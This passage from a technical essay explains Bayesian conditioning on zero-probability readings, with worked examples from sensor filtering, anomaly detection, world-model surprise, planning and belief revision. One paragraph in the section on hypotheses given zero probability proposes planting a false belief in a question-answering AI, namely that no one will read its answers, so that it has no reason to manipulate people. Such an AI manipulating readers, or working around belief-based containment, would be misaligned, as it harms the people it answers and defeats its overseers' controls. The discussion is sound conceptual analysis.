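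To write the program in Saad's form, the programmer would have to decide what the agent sees. If the agent sees a number and the name of the instrument, it knows which branch the program took. If it sees only a number on a display, both branches may remain possible. The units of height should then matter, because they change the number displayed.

Jacobs's widths make sense in a different situation, where they are part of the evidence. Suppose a clinic tosses a coin to choose between two tests, and reports only that a patient passed. A patient passes the height test if their measured height is within half a centimetre of 2 m, and the weight test if their measured weight is within half a kilogram of 90 kg. By the ratio formula, the probability that the clinic measured the height is about 0.38. If the clinic's tolerance for weight is ten times smaller, that probability is about 0.86. Saad's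 description of the widths as arbitrary doesn't apply here.

### Posteriors that no algorithm can compute

Software may be unable to compute a posterior even when it is well defined. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) proves that no algorithm can condition every model that a computer can sample from, even with unlimited time.

One obstacle is that an algorithm can read only finitely many digits of an exact value before it answers. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a value is drawn from a distribution that gives every fraction between 0 and 1 positive probability, or uniformly from all real numbers between 0 and 1. The correct posterior probability of the first source is 1 if the value is a fraction and 0 for almost every value that isn't. Finitely many digits can't show whether the value is a fraction, so the algorithm can't compute this posterior.

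A similar problem arises if the algorithm has access only to approximations of the model. We can take any model in which a reading of exactly 4 has probability zero and add a tiny probability that the sensor sticks at 4, with any beliefs we like about the hidden state when it sticks. The new model is almost the same as the old one, but its posterior after a reading of exactly 4 is whatever we chose.

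The main theorem concerns one fixed model whose posterior is continuous on a set of readings with probability one. The model picks a computer program at random, choosing program number n with probability proportional to 1/5ⁿ. It then generates a reading one binary digit at a time, running the chosen program one more step for each digit. Every digit is a fair coin toss, except the one at the step where the program halts, which is 0 with probability 2/3. A computer can easily sample from this model, because sampling doesn't require working out in advance whether the program will halt.

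Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each program's prior probability by the density of the reading given that program, then dividing by the total over all programs. The density is 1 if the program never halts, and 4/3 or 2/3 if it does. Multiplied by a constant, the total has one base-5 digit for each program, which is 3 if the program never halts and 2 or 4 if it does. An algorithm that could compute the posterior could therefore determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

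Ackerman and colleagues modify the model so that the posterior changes continuously at every reading, but it remains uncomputable. The continuity requirement singles out one posterior for each reading but doesn't provide a way to calculate it.

If a sensor adds independent noise whose density is bounded and computable, the posterior can be computed with the ordinary density formula, even if the posterior given the noiseless value is not computable. This helps explain why conditioning works so often in practice, since many scientific models include such noise. But a computable posterior can still be slow to compute, because conditioning can be as hard as breaking a code even when there are finitely many outcomes.

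The result gives less support to adding artificial noise to a noiseless model. In Ackerman and colleagues' example, the posterior approaches the noiseless one as the noise shrinks, but no algorithm can compute how little noise is enough for a given accuracy. Such an algorithm could also be used to compute the noiseless posterior, which is uncomputable.

The same reasoning applies to narrow intervals. A recent system called SLICE, which converts continuous programs into discrete ones, relies on them. It can handle an exact reading that has positive probability, but it returns no posterior if every run that satisfies the observation has probability zero. *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2026), which describes SLICE, advises users to replace a zero-probability reading with a narrow interval, if that is what they mean. The user then has to choose the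 width.

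## What should an agent with continuous sensors condition on?

A programmer who replaces an exact reading with a narrow interval has to choose the interval's width. A digital sensor rounds its readings to fixed steps, so the step size is a natural choice. The effect of the rounding depends on the size of the step relative to the sensor's noise. An agent can also go wrong by conditioning on a fact it computed from its readings, or by using a density to measure how strange a reading is.

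### Predict, then weight

An agent that receives a stream of readings can update with a Bayes filter, the continuous version of the recursion for worlds with finitely many states. It repeats two steps. Let b(x) be the agent's current density for the state x. After an action a, the agent predicts where the state has moved:

b⁻(x′) = ∫ T(x′ given x, a) b(x) dx,

where T is the density for moving from x to x′. When a reading z arrives, the agent weights each state by the density of that reading:

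b(x′) = η × p(z given x′) × b⁻(x′).

In *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, Kong and Indelman (2026) write the weighting step in this form, where the factor η makes the total 1.

Suppose a cart stands on a rail, and the agent's prior for its position in metres is a standard normal distribution. A range finder with a standard error of 0.1 reads 0.50. The posterior is normal, with mean 0.495 and standard deviation 0.0995. The agent then drives the cart forward by 1 metre, with a motor error of 0.1, so it predicts a position of 1.495 with a standard deviation of 0.141. If the next reading is 1.60, the estimate becomes 1.565, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

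The density formula is justified for these exact readings because they come from a known sensor. Conditioning on them one at a time gives the same posterior as conditioning on all of them at once.

### What a digital sensor reports

A range finder that rounds to the nearest 0.01 and shows 0.50 has reported that the unrounded reading was between 0.495 and 0.505. That event has positive probability, so the ratio formula applies. The agent weights each state by the probability of the interval,

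P(reading between 0.495 and 0.505, given x′) = ∫ p(z given x′) dz,

with the integral taken over the interval. Now suppose that a cheaper range finder has the same noise but steps 1 metre wide, and displays the middle of each step. On this one, 0.50 means "between 0 and 1".

| What the agent conditions on | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.50 (density) | 0.495 | 0.0995 |
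| between 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.0995 |
| between 0 and 1 | 0.456 | 0.297 |

The density gives the right answer to three digits with the fine steps, but it makes the agent badly overconfident with the coarse steps. In the coarse case, the density posterior assigns 95% probability to positions between 0.30 and 0.69, when the correct probability is about 40%.

As a rule of thumb, rounding adds about step²/12 to the variance of the noise. This is less than a thousandth of the range finder's own variance for steps of 0.01 metres, about 8% of it when the step equals the standard error, and more than eight times as large for steps of 1 metre. The density is therefore a safe shortcut when the step is small compared with the noise, regardless of the width of the prior.

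A stream of readings makes the error worse. Suppose the cart stands still and the coarse range finder shows 0.50 a hundred times in a row, with fresh noise each time. An agent that uses the density concludes that the position is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01. An agent that uses intervals learns only that the cart isn't close to either end of the step, so every position between about 0.25 and 0.75 remains plausible. Using the density also fails at the top of a sensor's scale, however fine the steps are, because a reading there means "this much or more".

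### Fitting densities to pixels

During training, rounding causes a different problem, because a model can raise its score without predicting any better. A camera records the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but designers often fit a continuous density to these numbers by maximizing the density at the training data. Suppose the model puts a spike of width w at each whole number, with 1/256 of the probability in each spike. The density inside a spike is 1/(256w), which is 1/256 for a width of 1 and about 3,900 for a width of one millionth. The training score grows without limit as the spikes narrow, although the model still gives every brightness the same probability. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) concludes more generally that a density need not approximate a probability.

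The usual remedy is to add a random number u between 0 and 1 to every pixel value, so that a brightness of 17 can land anywhere between 17 and 18. A spike at 17 then gains the model almost nothing. *Flow++* (2019) gives the reason, which for a single pixel with value x is

average of log p(x + u) ≤ log ∫ p(x + u) du = log P(x),

with u running from 0 to 1. The inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. P(x) is the probability of the interval from x to x + 1, so its logarithm can't exceed zero, and neither can the training score.

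This noise is less objectionable than the artificial noise that programmers add to noiseless models, since rounding down recovers the original pixel. But it can still cause problems. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) points out that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, get worse scores because they learn from pixels with bell-curve noise while researchers score them on pixels with uniform noise.

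### When two estimates agree

Agents often pass on conclusions instead of readings, and then the parametrization matters again. Suppose a robot estimates its distance from a wall with a camera and with a laser. The two estimates have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and the prior over the distance is uniform between 1 and 9 metres. A checking module compares the estimates and sends the planner only the message "they agree".

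If the module sends the message when the estimates differ by less than 5 cm, the planner should give a probability of 0.50 that the wall is more than 5 metres away, the same as before. If the module sends it when they differ by less than 1%, the probability should be about 0.70. The two rules give different answers for the same reason that the difference and the ratio of the bed temperatures did. If both sensors' errors were 10% of the distance, the answers would instead be about 0.27 for the 5 cm rule and 0.50 for the 1% rule.

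The planner can treat the message as an ordinary event with positive probability only if its model includes the module's rule. The experiment with rotating objects showed the same dependence on how an instrument decides that two angles match. Two modules could also send the planner contradictory messages. For estimates of 8.00 and 8.07 metres, a module with the 1% rule reports agreement, but one with the 5 cm rule doesn't.

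Sending the planner the two estimates is simpler. Anything a module computes from them alone then adds no information, so a planner that updates on the estimates and again on their agreement counts the same evidence twice.

### What survives a change of scale

Suppose a light sensor's reading is a positive number whose logarithm follows a standard normal distribution. On the original scale, the density is 0.40 at a reading of 1 and 0.66 at a reading of 0.37, so 0.37 looks more typical. On the logarithmic scale, the densities for the same readings are 0.40 and 0.24, so 1 looks more typical. The reading with the highest density also changes, from 0.37 on the original scale to 1 on the logarithmic scale.

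*Surprise* has the same problem. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017), a review, defines surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability of the sensory data. If an agent uses a density instead of the probability, the reading of 0.37 has a surprise of 0.42 on one scale and 1.41 on the other. Surprise can also be negative, because a density can exceed 1. A change of units adds the same constant to every surprise, which preserves the ranking but invalidates any fixed alarm threshold. A nonlinear change of scale can reverse the ranking.

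| Quantity | After a one-to-one change of scale for the readings |
|---|---|
| posterior over states | stays the same |
| ratio of a reading's densities under two hypotheses | stays the same |
| relative entropy of the posterior to the prior | stays the same |
| density of a reading | changes |
| surprise (negative log density) | changes |
| most probable reading | can move |

Two kinds of quantity stay the same when an agent converts its readings to a different scale. Some compare two densities at the same reading, so the conversion factor cancels, and others depend only on the prior and posterior. An agent with a digital sensor can also compute surprise from the probability of the interval of values that produce its reading, but the result depends on the sensor's step sizes. Halving every step adds the same constant to all surprises, but using finer steps in dim light than in bright light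 makes dim readings more surprising relative to bright ones.

Changing the scale of the readings doesn't change the most probable *state*, but describing the state differently does, as Yan and colleagues conceded. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) notes that posterior averages have the same defect. *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* (2005) removes it from both by adding a metric to the space of states, but the modeller then has to defend that metric. For a single quantity, an agent could report the median, which no increasing change of scale affects.

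Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, not how surprising the observation is. For the cart, a reading of 0.50 produces a relative entropy of 1.94. A reading of 0, the most ordinary one, still produces 1.81, because an accurate sensor changes the agent's beliefs a great deal whatever it reads. Microphone static that is unrelated to any state in the model produces zero, however odd it sounds.

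### Anomaly detection with a perfect model

Designers often want an agent to notice when its input is unlike anything in its training data. A standard method fits a probability density to the training data and flags inputs where that density is low. In a well-known failure of this method, models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, often assign higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on.

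Many researchers blamed inaccurate density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that the problem would remain if the estimates were perfect. For a single quantity x with a positive density p, choose any score s(x) you like, as long as it is continuous and stays above some positive number. Then define a new scale by

z(x) = ∫ p(t)/s(t) dt, with t running from 0 to x.

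The new scale stretches the neighbourhood of x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), so the density there becomes p(x) divided by that factor, which is s(x). We can convert z back to x, so no information is lost, but we have chosen how the inputs rank. If s is 1 everywhere, all inputs are equally normal. If s is low for a group of ordinary inputs, the detector flags them. When there are several quantities, we can get the same result by changing the scale of just one.

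Requiring the data to have a standard distribution doesn't help. Le Lan and Dinh prove that when the data consists of at least two quantities, a continuous one-to-one change of representation can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The change spreads the data evenly, rearranges a small region so that the two points trade places, and then undoes the spreading.

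They conclude that a detector shouldn't depend on the representation if it has unlimited data, and that density methods violate this principle. The principle seems too strict if the designer has chosen the representation for a reason. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, identify what such a reason would have to be. The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio

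density among anomalies / density among normal inputs.

If anomalies are spread evenly, the numerator is constant, and ranking by low density is optimal. But an even spread in one representation is uneven in another, so choosing a representation amounts to guessing where anomalies will appear. Järve and colleagues suggest that some representation always spreads the anomalies evenly. Even if they are right, finding that representation would require knowing how the anomalies are distributed.

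The choice of representation can greatly affect how well a density model detects anomalies. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of density model to the outputs of several pretrained image encoders instead of to pixels. They measured how often a random anomaly got a lower density than a random normal image, so 50% is chance. Averaged over four sets of anomalies, the result was 64% with the encoder MAE, 87% with DINO and 93% with DINOv2. On one set, photographs of plants and animals, the result was 41% with MAE and 99% with DINOv2.

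In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) still scored images by pixel density, but first added noise to them, using more for images that a pretrained encoder rated as less similar to the training data. Normal images then had higher densities than anomalies on ten pairs of data sets. The method worked about as well when they discarded the images and gave the density model only the noise. So the encoder was detecting the anomalies, and the density model was measuring how much noise Kim and Yoon had added.

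Using discrete categories doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a model that tracks the frequency of each dog breed makes any dog look about 100 times more anomalous than any cat. The paper recommends modelling only the attributes that separate normal inputs from anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh favour dividing the density of normal data by an explicit background density. This ratio doesn't depend on the representation, and other people can see and criticise the guess about anomalies. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that density models alone still do worse than dedicated classifiers.

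### Prediction error in learned world models

Many current world models don't assign probabilities to raw readings. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes models that predict pixels, continuous codes, discrete tokens and *joint embeddings*, where an encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers and the model predicts the next list. For example, Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) compresses video frames into continuous codes, while *Planning in 8 Tokens* (2026) compresses each observation into a handful of discrete tokens. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the recent trend is away from continuous codes and towards tokens or diffusion.

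If a model gives every token a positive probability, the ratio formula always works. The probability of a frame still depends on how the tokenizer divides up images, as with the dog breeds.

Joint-embedding models avoid the formula differently. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train an encoder and a predictor that outputs a single embedding for the next frame. If we read that output as a probability distribution, it gives probability zero to every other embedding, so almost every real frame would be a null event. This causes no problem because the agent never divides by a probability. It encodes the new frame and plans again from there.

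These models do produce a number that researchers treat as surprise. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) defines it as the squared error between the predicted and actual embeddings. Apart from constants, this is the negative log density of a normal distribution with fixed variance centred on the prediction, so it depends on the encoder just as a density depends on the choice of scale. LeWorldModel's training pushes the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution, which fixes their overall scale. But rearranging the embeddings, as in Le Lan and Dinh's proof, would preserve that distribution and still change the distances between particular frames.

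Maes and colleagues report that their model's surprise reliably detects physically implausible events. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, give reasons for caution. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopping at that height or continuing to fall. In both settings, V-JEPA 2, a large video model, had a higher average prediction error, the measure of surprise, when the ball stopped. Its error was therefore lower when the ball fell through the platform, which is impossible, than when it landed. An alarm threshold set on separate scenes was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and flagged about 69% of the lawful clips.

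In tests on other videos, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, and replacing the clip with a single repeated frame raised it. Colour changes raised LeWorldModel's error, even though the simulated objects behaved exactly as before.

A high error can also come from a weak model, whatever the embedding. A model that had learned how platforms work would predict that the ball stops there, and its error would be low in any reasonable embedding. A designer can't tell from a high error alone whether the physics, the colours or the model's weakness produced it. Pictures of the model's predictions can mislead too. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a robot world model that predicts features. A separate decoder turns them into video and has to fill in three of every four frames itself.

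### Planning with readings that never repeat

A planning agent also has to consider future readings and how it would respond to them. The POMCP algorithm does this by simulating many possible futures and arranging them in a tree, with a branch for each action and each observation that might follow. After many simulations, the common branches contain enough samples to show which action works best.

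Simulated readings from a continuous sensor never repeat, so every simulation starts a new branch and the search tree never grows beyond its first layer. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, examine a repair called progressive widening, which limits the number of branches and sends later simulations down existing ones. The tree then gets deeper, but each branch still contains only the one state that produced its reading. In the simulation, the agent therefore seems to know the exact state after a single reading, so the algorithm places no value on gathering information. Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that a version of this algorithm converges to plans with that flaw, so running it longer does not help.

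The POMCPOW algorithm adds the missing weighting step of the Bayes filter. When a simulation follows an existing branch, the algorithm stores the new state there with a weight equal to the density of the branch's reading given that state. Suppose a branch has the reading 0.50, the sensor noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and three simulations arrive with states 0.45, 0.60 and 1.20. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.59, 0.41 and almost zero, so the imagined agent remains unsure between two positions. Only ratios between densities at the same reading matter, so the plan doesn't depend on the sensor's units.

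Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested this on a problem where an agent has to stop exactly at the origin but can see its position clearly only near a light 10 steps away. A good plan is to go to the light first. POMCPOW scored 56 on average, while an agent using progressive widening without weights headed straight for the origin and scored −7. POMCP with the readings divided into bins did even better, scoring 61. But in a submarine hunt with eight sonar beams, POMCP with bins scored 28, against 69 for POMCPOW. In a driving problem where the agent didn't have to do anything extra to get information, an algorithm without weights beat POMCPOW.

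Bins are still necessary for some purposes. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) computes a complete policy in advance, so it needs a finite list of the observations the agent might meet, whereas an online planner can wait for the actual reading. *POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (2026) considers planning on raw readings intractable for robots with several kinds of sensors, because the number of possible observations grows so quickly.

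Kong and Indelman give the first guarantees that hold after a limited number of simulations for tree search with continuous readings. Their algorithm keeps a growing set of sample readings and assigns each new reading to the nearest sample, using a metric the designer chooses. The proof assumes that nearby readings lead to nearby posteriors. This is a stronger form of the continuity that singles out a posterior at each reading.

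The algorithm then updates as if the sample reading were the exact one, which is the density shortcut again. This works if the cells are small compared with the noise, but halving their width takes about 256 times as many cells when a reading consists of eight numbers. Even in a one-dimensional test with 5,000 simulations, the upper bound on the error at 90% confidence was about 2.0, while the total reward over the planning horizon could be at most about 2.9. In practice, the algorithm did about as well as POMCPOW, with average scores of 6.04 and 6.09.

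## What should an agent do when its model had ruled the observation out?

A Bayes filter works only if at least one state in the agent's model gives the reading a positive density. A particle filter, a common approximation, represents the agent's beliefs by a sample of possible states (particles) and weights each one by the density of the reading given that state. Suppose three particles put the cart at 0.45, 0.60 and 1.20 metres, and the model assumes that the range finder is never off by more than 0.3 metres. A reading of 0.50 metres gives only the third particle a weight of zero. A reading of 2.00 metres gives all three a weight of zero, so the filter would have to divide by zero to make the weights sum to one.

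Two smaller faults can look as if the model ruled the reading out. The model may allow the reading but have no particle near it, in which case adding particles helps. Or the density may be positive but too small for the computer to represent. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a reading 4 metres from every particle has a density of about 10⁻³⁴⁷, which a standard 64-bit number stores as zero. Working with logarithms fixes this.

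Neither repair helps if the model itself excludes the reading. A programmer can keep the filter running with a patch, but the patch is itself an update and needs a reason like any other. Making all the weights equal again amounts to ignoring the reading, as if the range finder had produced it at random. If the programmer instead scatters new particles around 2.00, the filter trusts the reading and discards everything else.

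### A hypothesis that no evidence can raise

An agent can also assign probability zero to a hypothesis instead of an observation. No observation can then raise that probability, because zero times any density is still zero. As long as some other hypothesis with nonzero probability allows the reading, the update works instead of giving 0/0, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong.

Suppose an agent gives probability zero to the hypothesis that John F. Kennedy was assassinated. To explain the films and the witnesses, it considers two kinds of hoax. In a clumsy hoax, each piece of evidence points to an assassination with probability 0.5. In a flawless one, the probability is 0.99, the same as if the assassination were real. The agent starts with a probability of 0.001 for the flawless hoax. This rises to 0.48 after ten pieces of evidence that all point to an assassination, and to 0.999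 after twenty. The agent then gives a probability of 0.989 to the next piece pointing the same way, while an agent that believes the standard story gives 0.99. If the first agent searches for the hoaxers and never finds any, it may adopt a stranger explanation, such as a shot that missed just as Kennedy died of an unrelated cause.

The agent's predictions become nearly normal, but it keeps the false belief. How much harm the belief does depends on the decision the agent faces. The agent would have sent the guards home if it had been in charge of Kennedy's security in Dallas, whereas decades later it would mostly be wrong about the past.

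Designers might even want a belief like this. A question-answering system that is certain nobody will read its answer has no reason to use the answer to manipulate people. The belief must not affect the system's other beliefs, so designers would tie it to something like a random event that erases the answer. Once somebody has read an answer, the system is in the same position as the Kennedy agent, and the designers can reset it.

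### When predictions converge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that explains this recovery. Let P be the true distribution over endless sequences of observations, and let Q be the agent's. Suppose that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, so that whatever Q gives probability zero, P does too. Then, with probability one under P, the largest difference

|P(B given the first n observations) − Q(B given the first n observations)|,

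taken over all events B about the future, shrinks to zero as n grows. The agent's opinions "merge" with the truth, even about events that depend on the whole infinite future. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stress that this kind of convergence doesn't require the future to resemble the past.

The condition is about observations, so an agent can meet it with the wrong explanation. The Kennedy agent does, because the flawless hoax gives every piece of evidence the same probability as a real assassination would. If the hoax has a prior weight of w, then Q gives every sequence of evidence at least w times its true probability. So however long the agent watches, its total surprise can exceed that of someone who knows the truth by at most log₂(1/w) bits, which is about 10 bits for a weight of 0.001.

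Without absolute continuity, predictions can stay bad forever even though every update is well defined. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed, unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After n tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is (heads + 1)/(n + 2). The coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After the run of 16 heads, the agent gives heads a probability of 0.67, and 32 tails follow. After the 32 tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.34, and 64 heads follow. Every finite stretch of this sequence had positive probability, but the agent was certain that the share of heads would converge, and it never does.

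Errors about one part of the world can also keep an agent from learning about another. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, gives an example in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An agent sees a stream of bits and has a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered ones, but none of its hypotheses fits the odd-numbered ones. Kosoy says the agent then fails to learn the pattern in the even-numbered bits.

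This is right only if the hypotheses link the two parts. Suppose 60% of the even bits and a third of the odd bits are ones. One hypothesis is right about the even bits but treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. The other is right about the odd bits but treats the even bits as fair coin tosses. After 200 pairs of bits, the evidence typically favours the second hypothesis by about 1,500 to 1, so the agent ends up wrong about the even bits. If both hypotheses treated the odd bits as fair, the odd bits wouldn't affect the hypotheses' relative probability, and the agent would learn the even bits correctly. It would also learn them correctly if its prior treated the two parts as independent, but then the designer has to know which parts of the world to separate.

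### What the catch-all contains

The most direct remedy is to give every possible observation a nonzero probability. A designer can use distributions whose tails never reach zero, or keep the main model and add a catch-all model for the observations it rules out.

Suppose the main model makes readings uniform between 0 and 1, and the alternative gives them a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The sensor reads 1.3. The main model's density there is 0 and the alternative's is 0.161, so if the alternative had prior weight w, its posterior probability is

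0.161w / (0.161w + 0 × (1 − w)) = 1.

The alternative's posterior probability is 1 whether its prior weight w was 1% or one in a million. The weight matters for readings that the main model allows. For example, a reading of 0.5 lowers the alternative's probability from 1% to about 0.2%. But if the main model excludes the reading, the agent believes whatever the alternative implies, and different alternatives imply very different things.

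| Alternative | Density at 1.3 | Probability that the next reading is between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| bell curve with standard deviation 2 | 0.161 | 0.19 |
| uniform between 0 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| uniform between 0 and 1, except that 1% of readings are glitches drawn from the bell curve | 0.0016 | 0.99 |

If the catch-all contains all three with equal weights, a reading of 1.3 gives them probabilities of 24%, 75% and 0.2%. So the alternatives' relative weights still matter, although their total doesn't. A catch-all defined only as "something else" doesn't help, because it doesn't specify a density at 1.3.

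The reading also permanently reduces the main model's probability to zero, like that of the assassination in the Kennedy example. Even a million further readings between 0 and 1 couldn't raise it. The glitch hypothesis avoids this problem because it allows each reading to be faulty separately. In the three-way mixture, ten further readings between 0 and 1 would raise the glitch hypothesis's probability from 0.2% to about 75%. For a physical sensor, it therefore seems better to include faults in the model of each reading than in a rival model of the whole world.

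### Backup beliefs

The alternative's weight makes no difference after an excluded reading, so it could be zero, provided the agent has a rule for bringing the alternative in. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) studies agents that work down a ranked list of beliefs, as the greenhouse program did when its display went blank. Game theorists need such rules because a player may see a move they were certain nobody would make. David Kreps and Robert Wilson suggested in 1982 that the player should then turn to their "second most likely hypothesis", and so on down the list. Dominiak and colleagues prove that for finite models, working down such a list gives exactly the conditional probability systems that Roger Myerson introduced into game theory, which treat conditional probability as basic.

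The theory of belief revision gives a similar answer for agents that believe or disbelieve things without assigning probabilities. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed what are now called the AGM postulates. These require an agent to accept the news, to stay consistent if the news is consistent, and simply to add the news to its beliefs if there is no conflict. Adam Grove showed in 1988 that an agent satisfies the postulates if it ranks possible worlds by plausibility and believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds that fit the news. The postulates don't supply the ranking, and they barely constrain how it should change before the next surprise.

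Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, lets the choice of backup depend on how well it explains the news. The agent has a prior over priors, which gives each candidate distribution π a weight ρ(π), and a threshold ε. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the candidate that has the largest weight.
2. If this candidate gave the news A a probability above ε, the agent updates it by the ratio formula.
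3. Otherwise it scores every candidate by ρ(π) × π(A), switches to the one with the highest score, and updates that one.

Dominiak and colleagues show the difference with a coin that could land on a face, on its thick edge, on a worn, thinner edge, or on one of two marked spots. The agent's usual belief allows only the faces. One backup belief gives the thick edge a probability of 7/8 and the thin edge 1/8, and a second splits its probability equally between the spots. The agent then learns that the coin landed neither on a face nor on the thick edge. If it uses a ranked list that puts the edges before the spots, it concludes that the coin is on the thin edge. Suppose it instead uses Ortoleva's rule with a threshold of zero and weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 on the usual, edge and spot beliefs. The edge belief then scores 1/3 × 1/8, or about 0.04, and the spot belief scores 1/6 × 1, or about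 0.17, so the agent concludes that the coin is on one of the spots.

Ortoleva's rule seems more sensible here, because it penalizes the edge belief for having made the news unlikely. But it can make the agent inconsistent. If the agent learns only that the coin isn't on a face, the edge belief scores 1/3 and the spots belief 1/6, so the agent becomes certain that the coin is on an edge. It would then give away a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin is on a marked spot. If it next learns that the coin isn't on the thick edge either, it becomes certain that the coin is on a marked spot and would pay a dollar to get the ticket back. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit by adding a side bet on the second piece of news. Ortoleva requires only a weaker form of consistency. If A makes the agent certain of B, B makes it certain of C, and C makes it certain of A, it must have the same beliefs after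 A as after C.

*A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that an agent that rarely changes its model is exposed only to small Dutch books. Performance matters as well as consistency, and *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some non-Bayesian rules can outperform Bayesian updating when all of an agent's models are wrong.

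However, an agent that can list its candidates and their weights could use the whole mixture as its prior from the start. It would then give the thin edge a probability of 0.2 and the spots 0.8. It wouldn't need to change models, and the bookmaker couldn't exploit it. The main advantage of switching is that the agent has to compute with only one model at a time.

A threshold above zero is meant to extend the rule to events that the model considered possible but very unlikely, such as a financial crisis for an investor. The rule, taken literally, would reject a continuous sensor's model after every reading, because each exact value had probability zero. Long records of discrete observations cause the same problem, because any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million. The designer therefore has to choose in advance which events count as unexpected,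 such as a reading outside the range to which the model assigned 99.9% probability.

Sometimes the right explanation isn't on the list, and the agent has to add a possibility it had never considered. According to a principle called reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities should then keep their probabilities relative to each other. If the greenhouse program considered a working heater nine times as likely as a broken one, it should keep that ratio after adding "the building is on fire". Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann tested this with human participants and found no systematic departures from it when the new situation contained elements of the old one. But the principle doesn't determine how much probability the fire should get, and the program needs that number when its thermometer reads 57 °C.

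### Every computable world

Catch-alls and backup lists depend on somebody thinking of the right alternatives. A universal mixture tries to include them all. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define it as

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

where x is a finite string of observations and ν₁, ν₂ and so on are all the distributions whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. (Their totals may fall short of 1, because a program can stop producing output.) Every weight is positive, for example 1/(i(i + 1)). So every finite record has positive probability and the ratio formula never fails. If a computable process generates the observations, the mixture contains that process, and its predictions converge to the truth.

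The mixture isn't computable. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, plans with a mixture of this kind, and its behaviour is harder to compute than any environment in its class. A world that contains AIXI, or another agent like it, therefore lies outside the class. A natural fix is to let the mixture predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this version can fail even in a simple world that returns each bit the agent outputs. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the mixture never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will copy the last action. As with Kosoy's odd and even bits, an unpredictable half of the sequence prevents the agent from learning the regular half.

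The result is limited in two ways. First, Wyeth and Hutter choose the actions adversarially and don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. Second, they show that rescaling the mixture so that the probabilities of the next symbol always add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic computable environment. It is an open question whether something similar holds for random environments.

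A more thorough repair enlarges the class until it contains agents that reason about the class. Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to what the other players actually do. This is hard to arrange when players predict each other, because each player's best strategy may fall outside the set the others consider. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class that contains all computable strategies and also the best responses to beliefs over the class. Its definition of a grain of truth requires each player's true environment to be absolutely continuous with respect to that player's beliefs, which is Blackwell and Dubins's condition. The programs in the class can consult a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers queries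 about what such programs will do, including the program making the query. Meulemans and colleagues use the same device for agents that predict their own actions as part of the universe.

A program can approximate these strategies as closely as we like, but it can't compute how close its approximation is. Wyeth and Hutter also consider the assumption that the agent has unlimited computing power a serious limitation. A real agent must use a far smaller class, and the world will almost certainly fall outside it.

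### Sets of environments

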